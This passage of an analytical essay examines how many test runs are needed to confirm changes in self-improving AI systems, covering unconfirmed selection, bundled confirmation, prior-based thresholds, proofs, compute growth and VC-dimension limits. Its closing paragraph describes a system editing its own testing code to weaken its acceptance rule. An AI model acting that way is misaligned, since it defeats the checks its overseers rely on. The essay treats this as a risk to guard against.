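| Confirm at 5%, whatever the gap | 42,400 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

When only one candidate in five is good, some testing is essential, but full confirmation is still inefficient. Requiring a lead of 0.9 points gains more than twice as much per run as full confirmation, even though a quarter of the accepted changes are harmful. Wald's test does slightly better, and it also keeps the error probability at 5%, because every gap here is at least one point.

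Unconfirmed selection does worst when all the proposals are equally harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that, in this case, a system that keeps whichever candidate scores best on fresh tasks declines steadily, even though every change it accepts looks like a gain. Testing more candidates per round speeds up the decline, because one of them is more likely to look good by luck.

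The harm from a bad change can also exceed the gain from a good one. The main danger is damage that the score doesn't measure, such as a security hole. By the earlier limit on simple regret, a harmful candidate lowers the measured score by at most 0.38 points on average with 2,000 runs, while a one-point improvement raises it by 0.67. If half the candidates are good, the unconfirmed rule stops being worthwhile once an accepted bad change does harm equivalent to about two points.

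It also matters whether the team can undo a mistake. A team that has kept its old versions can go back to one of them, but it can't undo what a bad version did to users, and it may struggle to remove that version's influence from training data.

### Confirmed and unconfirmed selection in practice

AlphaZero improved quickly without a gate. In the forest experiment with REUSE, keeping the highest-scoring candidate produced a similar final gain despite many false promotions. Two experiments with language models also showed that unconfirmed selection can do well.

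Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks, with four rewrites per round, and checked the results on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instructions, depending on the setting, and rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using stronger models to propose the rewrites changed these figures little.

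In a preregistered study, neither a second confirmation test nor a threshold based on earlier results did better over whole runs than keeping whichever version scored higher, although by the earlier calculation many of these loops should have needed a stricter rule. One possible reason is that the loops reused their test questions, which made an incumbent with a lucky score harder to replace, but Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect. The loops' own scores were still poor evidence of progress. They overstated the final version's accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

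Gao and colleagues compared acceptance rules over 30 rounds, with 200 validation tasks and five runs per setting. Keeping whichever version scored higher gained 23.6 points on average across the six combinations of benchmark and model, even though nearly half the accepted updates were inferior. In one setting, though, the score fell by an average of 8.5 points from its peak to a later low. PACE gained 22.4 points. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine gained nothing because it accepted no updates in any run, and another gained 2.8 points.

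Their own rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are seriously harmful, rather than the chance that a run contains any. Each accepted update therefore allows a later test to be less strict. TRUST gained 24.8 points, and only 2.8% of its accepted updates were inferior. It gained 1.2 points more than keeping whichever version scored higher, a difference of little more than one standard error, but it avoided nearly all the temporary losses. The formal guarantee was much weaker, allowing up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose ten points or more.

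Strict confirmation can therefore stop progress when tests are small, while a looser statistical rule can prevent most bad updates without slowing the system. All these experiments used scores that developers could easily check and changes they could easily reverse.

### Confirming several changes at once

The G/Δ³ scaling applies only if the system confirms each step separately. It could instead accept ten one-point improvements provisionally and then compare the final version with the original. Confirming the ten-point difference takes about 420 runs, compared with 424,000 for separate tests.

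Bundling changes saves less when both systems are tested on the same tasks, because a bundle alters more outcomes than a single change. Suppose each of ten changes affects the result on a different 3% of tasks. Bundling them raises the discordance rate from 3% to 30%, and the bundle needs about a hundredth as many tasks as ten separate tests.

Bundling works only if the changes help on average. If good and bad changes are equally common and the system accepts them without testing, the bundle has an expected gain of zero. Testing each change with a few runs, then testing the bundle reliably once, avoids this problem. In the earlier example, 21 unconfirmed rounds gained 3.6 points on average, and confirming a gain of that size takes only about 3,300 more runs.

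The final test shows that the bundle is better, but not which changes helped. The bundle may include harmful changes, and changes that work separately may conflict when combined. A team that needs to know whether a particular change is safe still has to test that change.

### Using what is already known

A tester who has seen many earlier edits can estimate how often they help and by how much. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement error is independent with standard deviation e, Hu and Tang show that the largest expected gain in one round comes from accepting the best candidate when its measured lead exceeds

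−μ × e²/s².

Suppose edits lose one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points, and the discordance rate is 10%. To be worth keeping, an edit must then lead by 0.25 points on 1,000 shared tasks, or by 2.5 points on 100. Keeping every edit that scores higher is the best rule only when the average effect of edits is zero.

This rule needs no extra runs for each decision, but it doesn't guarantee an error level for every possible candidate. It also depends on accurate estimates of μ and s, whose values may change as easy improvements run out. The rule accounts for only one round at a time, which may partly explain why Hu and Tang's version did not improve whole runs.

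Similarity between the versions is a more dependable way to reduce the number of runs. Running both on the same tasks reduces it by a factor of about five when the discordance rate d is 10%. The reduction can grow as changes get smaller. If the discordance rate of small edits stayed at about five times the gap Δ, as in Singh's compressed models, confirming each edit would take a number of tasks proportional to 1/Δ, and the number needed to confirm a total gain of G would scale as G/Δ² instead of G/Δ³. Randomness in an agent's output limits this reduction.

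The system can also reuse results. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (2026) introduces BranchCert, a method that compares a batch of candidates with one shared set of the incumbent's scores and uses results from earlier rounds. With eight candidates, sharing the incumbent's scores reduces the sets of runs from 16 to nine. If the winner's results then serve as the next incumbent's scores, the next round needs only eight. This kind of sharing can't save more than half the runs, because every new candidate still has to attempt the tasks.

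### Proving part of the result

A system that can't prove a change is beneficial overall may still be able to prove something useful about it. For example, if it can prove that a faster subroutine gives the same outputs as the old one, it doesn't need any task runs to show that accuracy is unchanged.

A proof can also narrow the test to the tasks that a change could affect. Suppose a change raises the overall success rate by one point and provably cannot affect 95% of tasks. The whole gain must then come from the other 5%, where it is 20 points. If the success rate on those tasks rises from 40% to 60%, confirming the gain takes about 105 runs instead of 42,400. This works well for changes to a parser or a tool that only some tasks use, but it is much less useful for changes to a prompt or a model's weights, which could affect every answer.

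No automatic checker can replace testing completely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently expressive agents, no computable procedure can approve every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. This rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but a checker could still prove many ordinary improvements and skip the rest.

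### Cheaper runs and more computing capacity

Cheaper runs reduce the cost of a test but not the number of runs it needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten per year. With a fixed budget, the smallest detectable gap would then shrink by a factor of two to three each year. But much of the progress on benchmarks came from more expensive models, and a self-improving system has to test its current version, not last year's.

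Smaller benchmarks also reduce computation. Hugging Face cites reductions of 100 to 200 times for ordinary question benchmarks, with almost no change in the rankings. The reduction is only 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks, and there is no general method for shrinking benchmarks in which each run trains a model. Even the large reductions may not help a system that makes small edits, since very small benchmarks often fail to distinguish similar versions.

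Stopping each run early can also change what the test measures. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that tests with modest limits on computation understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. Such a test could miss an improvement that appears only when an agent has more time to work.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI, Li estimated that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If testing keeps a constant share of the capacity to run agents and each run uses the same amount, a tester can do 4.6 times as many runs after a year. The smallest detectable gap then falls by a factor of √4.6, or 2.1, so a team that could detect a one-point gap can now detect one of about half a point. At that rate, detecting a gap one-tenth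 as large would take three years.

The benefit over a whole series of improvements is smaller because smaller steps also require more tests. With 4.6 times as many test runs, a system can confirm a ten-point total gain in steps of 0.6 points instead of one point. If the available improvements shrink faster than this as capacity grows, the system will not have enough runs to confirm each one separately.

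Testing may not keep a constant share either. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently doubled about every month. If agents' output of candidates grows at anything like that rate, the backlog of untested changes could grow much faster than the capacity to test them, and longer agent runs would make this worse.

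### A separate limit on learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin study a different statistical limit in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They ask whether a system that changes its own learning process can still learn reliably from a finite set of examples. They count learning as reliable if enough examples give the learner a high probability of coming close to the best predictor available to it, whatever the distribution of examples.

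Whether a system can still learn reliably after modifying itself depends on the whole family of predictors it could reach through self-modification. The family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Reliable learning provably survives self-modification if and only if this dimension is finite.

One of their examples is a classifier that uses a polynomial to separate points on a line. Raising the polynomial's degree never makes its best fit to the existing data worse, so a system that rewards fit may keep raising it. A polynomial of degree d can produce any labelling of d + 1 points. Without a limit on the degree, the system can fit any finite set of labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that the classifier will do well on new data.

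Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if the new predictors stay within a family chosen in advance, with VC dimension at most K, and the validation error falls by more than 2ε_V + τ. Here τ is the required true improvement, and ε_V is a margin of error that holds for every predictor in the family at once. Apart from constants,

ε_V = √((K + ln(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of validation examples. The system can therefore reuse the same examples for any number of changes. Each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ, so a system that is ten points above the lowest error possible in the family can accept at most ten changes with τ set to one point.

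This protection takes far more data than comparing two fixed versions. With K = 1,000, a margin of half a point requires about 40 million validation examples if the unstated constant is one. Any system limited to programs of a fixed size has a finite VC dimension, because there are finitely many of them. But for programs of up to one megabyte, this only bounds the dimension at about eight million, and the same margin would then take about 320 billion examples.

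These figures are for the worst case over all data distributions. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than such bounds predict. Their theorem also assumes that the distribution of examples stays fixed, which may not hold for a system that takes on new kinds of work as it improves.

The two limits are largely independent. Under the earlier assumptions, a tester still needs 42,400 runs to confirm a one-point improvement, even if the system has a small, fixed family of predictors. If the system's flexibility is unlimited, the general guarantee about learning no longer holds, but a tester can still freeze any two of its versions and compare them on fresh tasks.

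Both kinds of guarantee depend on the acceptance rule staying in force. A system that can edit its own testing code could weaken the rule and then accept changes the original rule would have rejected. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring any change to the rule to preserve the same limit on capacity. They do not claim to solve the regress that arises when the rule for changing the rule also needs protection.
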